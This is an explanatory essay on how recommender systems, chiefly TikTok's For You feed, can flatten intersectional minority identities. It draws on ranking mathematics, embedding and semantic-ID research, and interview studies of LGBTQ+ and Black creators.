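# How recommender systems reduce minority and intersectional identities to broad categories

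## Feeds, tags and intersecting identities

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks posts for each user, mainly by predicting what the user will engage with. Most research on this subject concerns the short-video app TikTok, where a recommender system fills the For You feed, the stream of videos users see when they open the app. The feed draws on far more than the accounts they follow. In interviews with researchers, people with several minority identities repeatedly complain that the feed picks up one of their identities and then shows them videos that reflect the most general version of it.

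In 2020, researchers interviewed 16 LGBTQ TikTok users, including a Black college student in the American Midwest. Her feed had plenty of "gay TikTok", as users call the loose body of videos by and for gay people. But "it was basically white, gay TikTok", lead researcher Ellen Simpson recalls in University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into ‘dual experience’ of LGBTQ users on TikTok*, and the student found no Black gay TikTok to join. An Indigenous participant enjoyed videos in which people from tribal communities engaged with their Native identities, but following that content also brought her videos of people appropriating her culture.

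Both women's feeds took some account of who they were. In *For You, or For"You"?*, Simpson and Semaan (2021) describe the same two effects in their interviews with 16 LGBTQ+ users. The feed affirmed LGBTQ+ identity but also violated the identities of individual users. Whether and how the software itself produces this pattern depends first on the information it has.

### How the feed chooses

According to TikTok's *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, as it stood in mid-2024, the system first retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation and qualify for recommendation. For each video, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to take actions such as finishing it, liking it, sharing it, commenting on it, skipping it or following its author. The system then combines these estimates into a single score and ranks the videos from highest to lowest.

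TikTok does not give the formula there. The simplest candidate is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,v)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,v)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $v$ is the video, $a$ runs over the possible actions, and the weight $w_a$ sets how much each action counts. As an invented example, suppose that finishing a video counts 1, sharing it counts 5 and skipping it counts −1. A video with a 50% chance of a finish, a 2% chance of a share and a 30% chance of a skip scores 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.3. Another with chances of 40%, 10% and 30% scores 0.6 and ranks higher. Any formula of this kind ranks videos by what the viewer is expected to do, so a video's fit with her sense of who she is affects its rank only to the extent that it changes her actions.

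If top-ranked videos are too similar, for example because they use the same sound, the system swaps some of them out. It then applies fixed rules, which require the feed to include creators from the user's region and exclude videos from users under 16. Whether the similarity check makes a feed less monotonous depends largely on what counts as similar. Ten videos by white gay men might pass if each had a different soundtrack. TikTok gives the shared sound only as an example of similarity, so this is only a possibility.

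The recommender records what the user does next and learns from these actions, which are called engagement signals. It also learns from other people's actions. TikTok explains that if another user has engaged with two of the same videos as you, the system may predict that you will also engage with a third video that this person has interacted with. This could have produced the Black student's feed. She may have watched two popular coming-out videos to the end. If most of the other people who finished those videos were white, the system would have drawn her recommendations from what they watched next. This explanation is a guess, and nobody has traced what happened to her feed.

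Outside research broadly supports the claim that TikTok gives a lot of weight to behaviour. *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, a study of user control, contrasts the feed with services where new users begin by choosing friends or accounts to follow. TikTok starts from implicit signals, such as how long someone watches a video, which leaves users less explicit control. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They’ve Over-Emphasized That One Search*, cite a 2022 experiment that used controlled accounts to vary one factor at a time. In that experiment, follows, likes and the share of a video watched had the strongest influence on which videos the feed showed next, ahead of language and location.

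TikTok's own description of how it recommends videos still calls for some caution. ISD's *Towards transparent recommender systems* cites 2024 research which found that some of the short explanations TikTok attaches to recommended videos were false. One account that had never commented on anything got the explanation "You commented on similar videos."

The American version of the system may also be changing. In January 2026 TikTok's new US joint venture said it would retrain the recommender on US user data, in a statement published by Silver Lake, one of its investors. Four months after the deal, Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the venture had released little further information and no timetable or status update. All the user interviews described here predate the deal.

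### What tags add

A tag is a label attached to a post or a user, either by people (a hashtag) or by the platform (a topic, language or interest label). The signals TikTok lists for a video include its hashtags, soundtrack, length, region of origin and author's language setting. TikTok (2023) also mentions captions. For the user, the list includes region, device language, operating system, follows and recent interactions. TikTok calls the list non-exhaustive. It does not include race, gender or sexuality, so if these shape the feed through the listed signals, they do so indirectly, such as through hashtags, language or viewing habits.

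Hashtags are useful to a recommender because they describe a video before anyone has watched it, but they can be very broad. Lutz and Aragon (2024), in *We're not all construction workers*, counted over 4 million videos and 70 billion views under the hashtag "Latino". The word covers people with roots in 33 countries. More than 200 million people in Latin America speak Portuguese rather than Spanish, and the region has over 300 languages, many of them Indigenous. A user's language setting adds little detail. It cannot distinguish a Mexican American from a Cuban American, or show that someone who sets her phone to Spanish is Zapotec.

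A creator can put several hashtags on one video, such as one for race and another for sexuality, and the pair is much more specific than either tag alone. Tags therefore need not be coarse if the system learns from the combination instead of treating each tag separately, but TikTok's description does not make clear which it does.

Some of the platform's labels apply earlier and determine which videos can be recommended at all. In a report covering late 2025, published by California's attorney general, TikTok describes eligibility standards meant to keep the For You feed "appropriate for a broad audience". A video that fails these standards can't appear in anyone's For You feed, even if it would have been ideal for a few users. Users can mark a video "Not interested", filter out a word or hashtag, or refresh the feed and start over. These tools remove content, but none lets the Black student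 ask for gay TikTok with more Black people in it.

### Intersectionality

American courts heard complaints with the same structure as the student's long before feeds existed. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined cases in which Black women sued their employers for discrimination. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged a seniority system that protected the longest-serving workers in a layoff. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and in a later recession it laid off all those it had hired after 1970.

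The court agreed to look for race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had been hiring women, all of them white, for years before 1964. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. Counting all the company's female employees together conceals the injury, which appears only when Black women are counted separately.

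Crenshaw inferred that white women's experience had set the boundaries of sex discrimination in law, and Black men's experience those of race discrimination. The law then protected Black women only where their experience coincided with that of one group or the other. Intersectionality is the claim that a Black woman's situation, for example, is not the sum of what is true of Black people and what is true of women. Crenshaw uses the image of a crossroads, where traffic may hit a person from any one direction or from several at once.

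Crenshaw's claim is more modest than some later uses of "intersectionality". She allows that Black women sometimes meet the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, and sometimes both kinds together. But she argues that they also meet discrimination specific to Black women. Similarly, the broad category a feed uses is not always wrong for the people in it. The Black student may well have enjoyed much of the gay TikTok she saw, but she missed videos specific to being both Black and LGBT. A measure such as "share of LGBT videos in the feed" would not detect that gap.

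Another of Crenshaw's cases shows why simply treating the smaller group separately does not help much. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court refused to let a Black woman represent all the company's female employees, so she had to prove her case with figures on Black women alone. That group was so small that promoting two of them to supervisor would have met the expected share, and the court saw no discrimination in that. Fewer people belong to an intersection of two groups than to either group, so there is less evidence about them, including in the data that software learns from.

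### "Woman" as a statistical pattern

Unlike a judge, who has to name the classes that the law protects, a recommender can work without naming any. When a platform does sort people into classes, those classes may not have their ordinary meanings. Cheney-Lippold (2011), in *A New Algorithmic Identity*, studied marketing and web-analytics companies whose software inferred identity categories largely from people's web browsing. Without a user stating her gender, such software categorized her as a woman because her browsing correlated with that of accounts already in the category.

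Robin James, discussing this argument on The Society Pages in 2014, points out that the procedure is circular. The software classifies users as male, then revises what "male" means according to what the accounts in that category do. The system treats anyone whose clicks look masculine enough as a man, whatever that person would say. The same behaviour can also lead to different classifications. Watching *My Little Pony*, for example, may mark one user as a young girl and another as one of the show's adult male fans.

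This theory both supports and weakens the flattening argument. If mostly white users generate the data behind a "gay" cluster, the habits of white gay users define it, and a Black gay user is placed in it according to those habits. But a pattern learned from behaviour can also split into narrower ones, as the *My Little Pony* example suggests, and companies have a reason to want that. James got advertisements for baby and fertility products, which suit many women of her age and education, although she neither had nor wanted children. Facebook gave her buttons to say so. She argues that Facebook would earn more by showing her the combat boots she might buy than by treating her as an average woman in her thirties.

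### Folk theories

Hardly anyone outside TikTok can inspect its models, so researchers mostly ask users what they see and how they explain it. A user's explanation of how a platform works, based on experience rather than inside knowledge, is called a folk theory. Vera and Ghosh collected folk theories from 14 current and former TikTok users. One participant believed that a single search had shaped her feed for the next five weeks. Another, annoyed by sexually suggestive videos, thought that the system "just assumes" men want them. Nine of the 14 tried to get rid of unwanted videos by scrolling away quickly, because they believed the system measures how long they watch.

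The theory about viewing time matches what TikTok says about the signals it uses. The theory about men is harder to assess because the system may have inferred his sex, or the videos may have been popular with everyone.

People outside minority groups also believe that algorithms flatten people. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of ten Black women and non-binary creators, summarises earlier work on what average users believe about algorithms. One common belief is that algorithms are "reductive", meaning that they drift towards stereotypes and make mistakes because they lack human experience. Users from minorities may have more occasion to form this belief, and they may also recognise it quickly when an interviewer asks about identity. The samples are also small. Lutz and Aragon interviewed 19 people and surveyed 59, and only people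 who already saw Latin American content in their feeds could take part. Interviews of this kind are good evidence of what people encountered on the app and how they interpreted it, but weaker evidence of the cause.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the complaints and the theory amount to an argument that runs from the design of the software to its effect on people:

1. A recommender represents people and posts by a limited set of signals, such as viewing time, likes, hashtags, language and region.
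2. Those signals lose what is specific to an intersection, so that to the system a Black gay viewer looks much like gay viewers in general.
3. The loss reaches the feed: the viewer sees the broad version of one identity and little that belongs to the combination.
4. A feed of this kind harms users.

The premise about limited signals is close to a truism, since any model of a person leaves things out. The steps that follow it are harder to establish. A few signals can be enough if they are the right ones, and a few hundred videos watched or skipped may identify a Black gay student in the Midwest quite precisely without any label for her race. Even a recommender with an imprecise model of her might correct its mistakes as she responds. Some users may also be content with a broad feed, or prefer one that does not focus on their identity at all.

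A narrow feed can also have other causes. There may be few videos by Black gay creators to recommend, or moderators or eligibility rules may keep those videos from being recommended. Or the system may represent the student accurately and still rank the white creators higher because she, like everyone else, is more likely to finish a video that is already popular. In each case she would see the same feed, but better signals about her would not fix it.

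## How a recommender can lose an intersection

A recommender can hold information about people and videos as stored labels, tags or embeddings. A stored label is an entry in a fixed field of an account, such as gender or country. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or a video, learned from data so that similar users or videos have similar lists. Whether the first two premises of the argument hold depends on which of these forms a recommender uses and how it uses them.

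### Stored labels

A fixed field can hold only the values its designers allowed. In February 2014 Facebook added a "custom" gender setting with 56 new options, among them agender, genderqueer and non-binary. Rena Bivens then queried Facebook's data and reported in Culture Digitally's *Programming Violence* that the software recorded a gender based on the pronoun the user had chosen. Someone who picked "gender questioning" and the pronoun "she" appeared in the data as female. Someone who picked "they" appeared with no gender. The sign-up page still required every new user to choose male or female.

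Facebook must have stored the chosen gender somewhere, because the profile page displayed it. The finding therefore concerns the gender field that outside software could read. Bivens argues that Facebook had a commercial reason to keep this field binary, since advertisers wanted binary data. This doesn't show whether or how Facebook's own feed used gender, but it is a clear case of a distinction being lost before a model is trained. A model whose only gender data came from this field would have no record that a Latina user was genderqueer, though it might still infer something related from what the user watched.

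### Tags, and an example with two videos

Tags avoid this problem because a video can carry both "queer" and "Latina". The outcome then depends on how the model uses the two tags. In an invented set of 1,000 videos, 100 are tagged only "queer", 100 only "Latina", 2 both and 798 neither. A user engages only with the 2 that have both tags.

A simple model gives each tag its own effect and adds the effects together:

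$$\text{prediction}=a+b\cdot\text{queer}+c\cdot\text{Latina}$$

Each tag counts as 1 if the video has it and 0 if not. The method of least squares chooses $a$, $b$ and $c$ to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The two tags play identical roles here, so $b=c$, and the conditions for the minimum reduce to two equations:

$$1000a+204b=2,\qquad 102a+104b=2$$

They give $a\approx-0.002$ and $b\approx0.022$. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of a model that also has a term for the combination.

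| Videos | Number | Engaged with | Separate effects only | With a combination term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queer and Latina | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Only queer | 100 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Only Latina | 100 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Neither | 798 | 0 | about 0 | 0 |

The simple model predicts only 0.04 for videos that she always engages with, because the "queer" effect has to fit all 102 queer videos and she ignored 100 of them. The other 2 still score highest of the 1,000 videos, so she would see them first if the feed contained nothing else. In a real feed, they also compete with videos that the system scores on other evidence. A dance clip that 10% of all viewers finish might score 0.10, and a few dozen clips like that would push her 2 videos far down the list.

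The combination term fixes this by adding an effect $d$ that applies only when both tags are present. Here $d$ is exactly 1, but it is based on only two videos. If her real chance of engaging with a queer Latina video were 60%, there would be a 16% chance that she skipped both, in which case the model would have learned that the combination has no effect on her engagement. Engineers often reduce this risk with a penalty that pulls effects based on little data towards zero. If the model adds $10d^2$ to the squared errors that it minimises, $d$ falls from 1 to about 0.16 and the prediction for the two videos falls to about 0.2. The same penalty would barely change an effect learned from hundreds of videos.

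Many recommenders are less limited than this example because they turn the sum into a probability with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is close to 0 when $x$ is very negative and close to 1 when $x$ is very positive. Suppose the sum starts at −15 and each tag adds 10. A video with one tag reaches −5, a probability of 0.007, and a video with both reaches 5, a probability of 0.99. A model with separate effects can therefore pick out the intersection if its weights can grow large enough, though penalties on large weights make this harder.

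The example also considers only one user, whereas a recommender pools what it learns across users. If 5,000 people share her taste and have each come across the 2 videos, the system has 10,000 observations, which is plenty. Premise two is therefore too strong if it means that a recommender with limited signals must lose an intersection. It loses one when its model cannot represent the combination or has too little evidence about it, and a small group starts with less evidence.

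### Do embeddings make categories irrelevant?

An engineer might object that this criticism is out of date because modern recommenders learn from behaviour, without categories such as "queer" or "Latina" that could be too broad.

*Trinity* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, built for its Chinese short-video app Douyin. The system sorts videos into 1,024 fine clusters by how people engage with them, rather than by the tags humans would use. One cluster contained videos about relationships between parents and children, drawn from tags as far apart as news and law. Another contained videos of handsome men, both real and animated, and a third grouped scenery and food from places in the same province. A cluster for Black gay comedy could form in the same way without anyone naming it.

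Some large recommenders still use identity categories alongside behaviour. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a system that predicts which creator a user will engage with next. Its inputs include the user's country, language, gender and age, as well as their history of likes, follows and shares.

Even a system without such inputs can lose the combination, because it usually compares embeddings with a dot product, which multiplies the user's numbers by the video's numbers, position by position, and adds up the results. Suppose a model learns two numbers per video, and queer videos get (1, 0), Latina videos (0, 1) and videos that are both (1, 1). For a user with the numbers $(p, q)$, their scores are then $p$, $q$ and $p+q$. This is the model with separate effects again, although nobody entered a category. To represent a user who values the combination but neither part on its own, the model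 needs a third number, so that the combined videos become (1, 1, 1) and the user (0, 0, 1).

Training can find this third number if enough people treat queer Latina videos differently from other queer videos and other Latina videos, but it may not if few people have seen queer Latina videos. A recommender without categories doesn't need someone to choose the right labels, but it still needs enough data about the group.

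### One vector for a whole person

The simplest embedding represents all of a user's interests as one list of numbers, or vector. Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues (2020), in *PinnerSage*, show how this can go wrong on Pinterest, where people save images called pins. They merged the vectors of three pins, one for each of a user's interests in painting, shoes and science fiction. The merged vector best matched the concept "energy boosting breakfast".

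They then measured how well different summaries of a user's past predicted the next pin the user would click or save. An average of past pins, weighted towards recent ones, beat the most recent pin alone by 25%. Three vectors, one for each of three clusters of past pins, beat it by 98%. The 98% is an upper limit for the method, because they used the correct answer to choose which of the three vectors to use.

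PinnerSage, which Pinterest deployed, lets the number of vectors vary by user. It clusters a user's actions from the past 90 days and represents each cluster by one of its pins. A light user may have 3 to 5 clusters and a heavy user 75 to 100. To limit costs, the system samples only three clusters at a time to find recommendations, and it favours those with many recent actions. A minor interest keeps its own vector, but the system uses it less often.

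Splitting a user into many vectors may not help with intersections. The point halfway between unrelated interests such as painting and shoes is meaningless, but the point halfway between "queer" and "Latina" may be exactly where the queer Latina videos are. In the two-number example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (1, 1). Separate vectors for the two interests would instead point at the single-identity videos. The split protects a user's intersection only if it has its own cluster, which requires her to have already found and engaged with such videos.

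Trinity deals with a related loss, which Yan and colleagues call "interest amnesia". Douyin's models train continuously on the newest data. When a topic stops appearing in that data, even by chance, the models gradually lose track of the users who like it. This matters most at the retrieval stage, where the system narrows billions of videos to a set of candidates, because if retrieval drops a topic, the later ranking stage has no videos on that topic to rank.

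Trinity's remedy is to take up to 2,500 videos that a user finished, interacted with or watched for at least ten seconds, and count how many fall in each cluster. One part of it handles niche themes, using a "long tail" of 600 rarely seen clusters that together make up about 22% of all views. If a user has at least three videos in one of these clusters, Trinity treats the interest as real and may fetch more videos from it.

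In live experiments on Douyin, this part raised watch time by 0.069% and the number of different tags people watched by 0.546%. Views of finance videos rose by 0.9% and views of law videos by 0.5%, while views of films and games fell slightly. These are averages over the whole app, so the change was larger for the people affected. But finance and law are not minority identities, and the three-video rule cannot help a viewer if the system has never shown her videos from her niche.

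### When the main interest takes every place

A recommender can have evidence of a user's minor interest and still never recommend anything that matches it. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. The system must choose the list of ten films most likely to include the one the user plays next.

Suppose that the two genres are the same size and that the system cannot tell which film within a genre the user will pick. Each romance film is then 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely to be the next choice as each action film, so the ten most likely films are all romance. A list of those ten leaves out action, which makes up 30% of her viewing, even though the system's estimate of her tastes is perfectly accurate. Kaya and Bridge (2019) write in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations* that lists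 from a model trained for accuracy may leave lesser interests "under-represented or absent".

Steck, who worked at Netflix, proposed that the list should match the proportions in the user's history, so about seven romance films and three action films. The term for this property is calibration. Kaya and Bridge describe a common way to achieve it. The system builds the list one item at a time and picks the item with the highest value of

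$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{relevance}+\lambda\cdot\text{calibration}$$

where $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the proportions matter. Spotify has tried a version that adjusts the mix of music, podcasts and other content to the context. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, report that it raised engagement with the home page, particularly with under-represented types such as podcasts.

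Steck's arithmetic also applies to the Black student whose gay feed is mostly white. If 70% of what she watched was general gay TikTok and 30% was Black gay TikTok, a list built for accuracy could contain only general gay videos. Calibration would restore Black gay videos to three in ten, but only if the system's categories or clusters distinguish the two. If the system calibrates only on the category "gay", her whole history falls into that category, and ten videos by white gay creators match it perfectly.

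### Too few dimensions

The length of an embedding, called its dimension, also limits which rankings a recommender can produce. With one number per user and per video, a dot-product model can rank the videos in only two ways, which in practice are most popular first and least popular first. With two numbers for each, it can rank four videos in at most 12 of the 24 possible orders.

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, prove a general limit. For $n$ items and embeddings of dimension $d$, the number of different top-$K$ lists that a dot-product model can produce is at most

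$$n^{\min\{K,\,2d\}}$$

Each possible order corresponds to a region of the space of user vectors, and a lower-dimensional space can be divided into fewer regions. For a list as short as ten videos, the bound rules nothing out once $d$ reaches 5, and real embeddings have far more dimensions. Some lists of ten may still be impossible, because the theorem counts lists without identifying which ones the model can produce.

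In experiments, Ohsaka and Togashi trained a standard model on film ratings, song plays and product reviews, with dimensions from 64 to 4,096 for the films and songs. The models with the fewest dimensions recommended items that were much more popular. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed widely in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended. A company that chose between two such models on accuracy and storage costs would pick the smaller one, and its usual tests would show no loss.

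These results apply to models that compare users and items by a dot product. Large platforms favour such models for retrieval because the models can search an enormous catalogue quickly. A later ranking model can be more flexible, but it can only rank the candidates that retrieval returns. The experiments show that short embeddings hurt unpopular items, but they did not involve identity. An intersection suffers from this effect to the extent that its videos are unpopular.

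### Popularity bias and its feedback loop

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour what already gets a lot of engagement. One cause is that the system has more evidence about popular items. If 10% of suitable viewers would finish a video and the system shows it to ten of them, there is about a 35% chance that none of them finish it ($0.9^{10}\approx0.35$). A system that relied on the raw count would then stop showing the video, so its estimate would never be corrected. This would not happen to a video that already has thousands of views.

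A second cause is the geometry of embeddings. Most users prefer popular items to obscure ones, so most user vectors lie where the popular items score higher. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that any other item whose vector is close enough to the popular ones will also score higher than the obscure items for all of these users. The region where items get this advantage grows as the number of popular or obscure items increases. On a video app, this could help a newcomer who resembles the stars of gay TikTok before they have built any audience, but it might not help a creator whose videos differ from the stars' because they are about being both Black and gay.

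The bias can then reinforce itself, because a recommender learns from reactions to its own recommendations. Ohsaka and Togashi simulated this with the film and song data. They trained the model on half of each user's known likes, had it recommend 50 new items per user, added the ones the user actually liked to the training data, and trained it again. Over several rounds on the song data, the 64-dimensional model kept collecting reactions from users, but only to a small share of the songs. It did slightly worse than the models with 128 and 256 dimensions in the first round, and the gap grew over the next few. Most published tests run only one round, so they would miss this growth.

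In the example of the two videos, the loop limits how much pooling data across users can help. The system can learn about queer Latina videos from five thousand viewers with the same taste, but only after it has shown them some of these videos.

### Semantic IDs

Recommenders traditionally identify each video by an arbitrary number. Many newer ones use a semantic ID, a short code computed from the video's content, so similar videos share some symbols. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, lists deployments at Google, Meta and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Semantic IDs are attractive partly because they save storage. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports that they typically take up 50 to 100 times less space than the embeddings they replace.

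In the most common method, the system starts with the item's embedding $z$ and a codebook, which is a numbered list of reference vectors. It finds the reference vector nearest to $z$, writes down its number, subtracts that vector and codes the remainder with the next codebook:

$$r^1=z,\qquad s^l=\arg\min_k\lVert r^l-c_k^l\rVert^2,\qquad r^{l+1}=r^l-c^l_{s^l}$$

Here $s^l$ is the symbol at position $l$ and $c_k^l$ is the $k$-th vector in that position's codebook. The first symbol captures a broad group, and later ones add detail. Three codebooks of 256 vectors allow about 16.8 million codes, in principle more than enough to separate Black gay comedy from gay comedy in general.

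Real codes use this capacity imperfectly. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared eight ways of building codes for products in three Amazon categories. On average, 32.2% of an item's ten nearest neighbours among the original embeddings were still among its ten nearest after coding. Other nearby items had usually replaced the rest, so coding preserved the broad arrangement of items but not the fine one. *Semantic IDs for Recommender Systems at Snapchat* (2026) describes a more drastic failure, in which the codebook "collapsed" and the system used too few of its codes to tell fine features apart. Snapchat's engineers fixed this by changing the training and combining several kinds of information about each item.

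A model that recommends by generating an item's code can also lose items along the way. It writes the code one symbol at a time and keeps only the most promising beginnings, a procedure called beam search. Once it drops a beginning, it can no longer recommend any item whose code starts that way. In *ReSID*, Zou, Xing and colleagues (2026) tracked the items that users actually chose next through this process, with 20 beginnings kept at each step. After two of six symbols, the search had dropped 62.5% of the correct long-tail items. By the end, it had dropped 90.2% of them, compared with 58.7% of the correct popular items.

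Shared codes can also strengthen popularity bias. When several similar items are popular, all their engagement counts towards the symbol they share, so the model learns to produce that symbol more often. *CRAB* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far items' share of exposure exceeded their past share of engagement. The gap on this measure between items with the most popular symbols and items with the least popular ones was 1.8 times as large in a recommender with shared codes as in an older one without them.

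Engineers can reduce both problems. Chen and colleagues split the most overloaded symbols into several new ones, which cut one measure of the bias by 16.5% on one dataset with almost no change in accuracy, but splitting too many symbols made the recommendations worse. Zou and colleagues changed the search to favour less popular code beginnings that suit the user, and to accept codes that matched only in part. When Alibaba's international business deployed their system, the long tail's share of exposure rose by 4.0%, and clicks and advertising revenue also rose.

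The evidence on new items is mixed. *Beyond Item IDs* (2026) reports that recommendations of new videos improved when a major short-video platform replaced video numbers with semantic IDs in its record of what users had watched. But *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard code-generating model, tested on seven datasets, placed a correct item in its top 20 at most 0.3% of the time when that item was new. An older model without codes also did badly, though less so on most datasets.

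The difference probably comes from how the systems use the codes. On the video platform, the codes described what a user had already watched, and the system could use evidence about similar videos when it assessed a new one. The model that Peng and colleagues tested had to generate the new item's code itself, and it rarely produced symbols or sequences that were not in its training data.

Semantic IDs could also help or hurt a small intersection. Sharing symbols with mainstream gay comedy might give a Black gay comedian's first video an audience it would otherwise lack, or it might make the video hard to distinguish from the other videos that share them. None of these papers tests which happens. They compare popular items with rare ones and old items with new ones, mostly in shopping data, and nobody appears to have published a test of semantic IDs on content by or for minorities.

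### What is known of TikTok

All these mechanisms are possible on TikTok, but readers cannot tell from its public description which of them operate there. The description omits how many vectors represent a user, how long they are, whether the system calibrates the feed and whether it uses semantic IDs. Trinity is the most similar published system, but Yan and colleagues report its use on Douyin and Douyin Lite, not on TikTok.

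There is some direct evidence that one interest can crowd out another. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran automated accounts that scrolled through the For You feed. They assigned some accounts an interest in gaming, some an interest in food and some both. Each account rewatched and liked videos that matched its assigned interests, and followed their creators. For accounts assigned both interests, a statistical model estimated that 49% of the videos in the feed were about gaming and 18% were about food, although the accounts reacted to both in the same way.

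This resembles Steck's problem, but the cause may be different. Accounts interested only in food got 52% food videos, while accounts interested only in gaming got 67% gaming videos, so TikTok may have more gaming videos to offer or recognise them more easily. An early lead for gaming could also have grown, since every extra gaming video gave the account another chance to like one. Gaming and food are separate hobbies, so the accounts resemble a user with two unrelated interests more than one who wants videos that combine the two.

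The same audit is evidence against the simplest version of the popularity explanation. As the feed filled with videos that matched an account's interests, those videos tended to have fewer likes, so TikTok was going beyond its most popular videos to find them.

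## Identity flattening: who reduces whom

The losses described so far happen inside the software, but people also simplify themselves. Researchers use the term identity flattening for the reduction of a many-sided identity to the few attributes a setting accepts, and they studied it in online communities before applying the idea to feeds. On TikTok, creators may flatten themselves, viewers may push them to do it, and the recommender may do it to them. In all three cases, the creator usually sees one version of herself get more views than the others.

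### What the group will accept

Walker and DeVito (2020) used the term in *"More gay" fits in better*, a paper about power and harm in online LGBTQ+ spaces. As quoted by Lutz and Aragon, the paper describes how people reduce a many-sided identity to "a less complex presentation of identity" that they believe a space will find more acceptable. For example, a bisexual woman in a mostly lesbian group might talk about an ex-girlfriend and never mention her husband.

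In this definition, people reduce their own identities, and their belief about the group is enough to cause it, though that belief may be wrong. Lutz and Aragon write that people flatten themselves to protect against harm online, to fit in with a group's norms, or to get recognition for an identity that others have dismissed.

*Values (Mis)alignment* (DeVito, Walker and Fernandez, 2021) reviews research on the stigma and harassment that transgender people and people attracted to more than one gender face within LGBTQ+ spaces. Transgender people include other LGBTQ+ people among the threats they describe facing online. The paper attributes this partly to platforms' emphasis on growth and engagement, which helps reproduce offline power structures.

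It also gives reasons to want a simple shared identity. LGBTQ+ people have used one to organise against discrimination and win rights, and a strong collective identity seems to make a group's internal conflicts less destructive. A tightly defined identity helps against institutions, in which DeVito and colleagues include the platforms themselves, while a looser one helps against ignorance of how much LGBTQ+ people differ.

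In five design exercises with 31 American LGBTQ+ users, researchers identified two values, self-determination and inclusion. Self-determination suggests one way to judge a broad label, by whether the person chose it freely. A bisexual woman may choose to march as "queer" without being more specific, but she is less free if she uses that label because she expects hostility to a more specific one.

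### From the group to the feed

DeVito (2022) applied the term to TikTok in *How transfeminine TikTok creators navigate the algorithmic trap of visibility*. "Transfeminine" covers trans women and other people who transition towards femininity. DeVito described the creators' experience through five folk theories, and Vera and Ghosh summarise two of them. "Algorithmic community" is the theory that the way TikTok distributes videos clusters users, which encourages communities to form. "Identity flattening" is the theory that people reduce themselves to a limited set of acceptable attributes in places that discourage or stigmatise the rest.

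The two theories complement each other. Suppose a trans woman posts videos about her transition and about repairing motorbikes. If the transition videos reach people who respond and the motorbike videos don't, she gains an audience for only one part of her life. The clustering that connected her with a community also gives her a reason to stop posting about motorbikes, even though nobody in that community asked her to. In a discussion group, she could read other members' replies before deciding what to share, but on TikTok she has to infer what is acceptable largely from view counts, which can be low for many reasons.

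A large audience is also risky for these creators. According to the summary in *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025), they knew that promotion by the recommender brought both more opportunity and more attacks from anti-trans users. DeVito calls their strategies for limiting this risk "algorithmic trapdoors". Williams and colleagues connect the problem to *Trap Door*, a 2017 book about trans representation. When trans people visibly break gender norms, others may use that visibility against them or reduce them to a simple story. A creator may therefore have the most reason to show less of herself when her audience is growing.

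Flattening also differs from what Karizat and colleagues call Identity Strainer Theory, the belief that a feed filters out certain social identities. A flattened creator may still get many views, as long as she presents only the accepted version of her identity.

### Ten Black creators

Williams and colleagues define identity flattening more loosely, as minimising someone's identity and not allowing them to be multifaceted. This definition omits the person's own belief and choice. It also doesn't specify who does the flattening, though in their argument it is mostly TikTok's algorithm.

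The researchers recruited Black women and non-binary creators between March and July 2024. Thirty people applied, and the researchers interviewed ten. The other 20 either had no experience of shadowbanning, when a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people, or had started creating videos within the previous six months. Everyone in the sample already believed that TikTok had suppressed their videos, so the study cannot show how common this experience is. The ten creators covered varied subjects, including graduate school, fitness, cosplay and music, and had between 541 and 94,600 followers.

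A lifestyle creator complained that on social media she and others end up in "one box of a type of Black women". She thought Black women became popular on TikTok mainly through controversy, citing beauty videos that make fun of a Black girl's makeup or life choices. But she was pleased that more diverse representations of Black women had appeared online.

Three other creators, none of whom made videos about beauty, described the box they were put in as one about looks. A student athlete got more engagement, likes and followers when she wore lashes and had her hair and nails done, a style she called "Black Barbie". A creator who covers current events noticed the same with fresh lashes and styled hair. A graduate student was convinced that some of her videos did better when she had straight hair or a wig than when she wore braids or coily styles.

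The athlete also compared this look with TikTok's "clean girl" style of clear skin and a slicked-back bun. She felt that a Black woman with braids did not count as a clean girl, no matter how neat she looked. Williams and colleagues argue that white women can try on one trend after another and show different sides of themselves, while Black creators who join in are met with surprise or told they don't fit.

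Even a flattering label can be narrow. Another graduate student found "day in the life" videos easy to film because they fitted "Black excellence TikTok", which celebrates Black achievement. But she worried that promoting this idea could "isolate Black people or people of color who just want to be a person". She hesitated to post about her hobbies of coffee and yoga because she associated them with white men in Brooklyn and thought yoga videos had to look a certain way. In Walker and DeVito's sense, she was flattening herself by leaving out interests that she thought viewers did not expect from her.

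Some of the creators used #BlackTikTok or #BlackGirlTikTok to reach Black viewers, while others avoided such tags because they feared restrictions or wanted a broader audience. The current-events creator wanted TikTok to serve her videos to everyone, so that people would see it as normal for a Black woman to make them.

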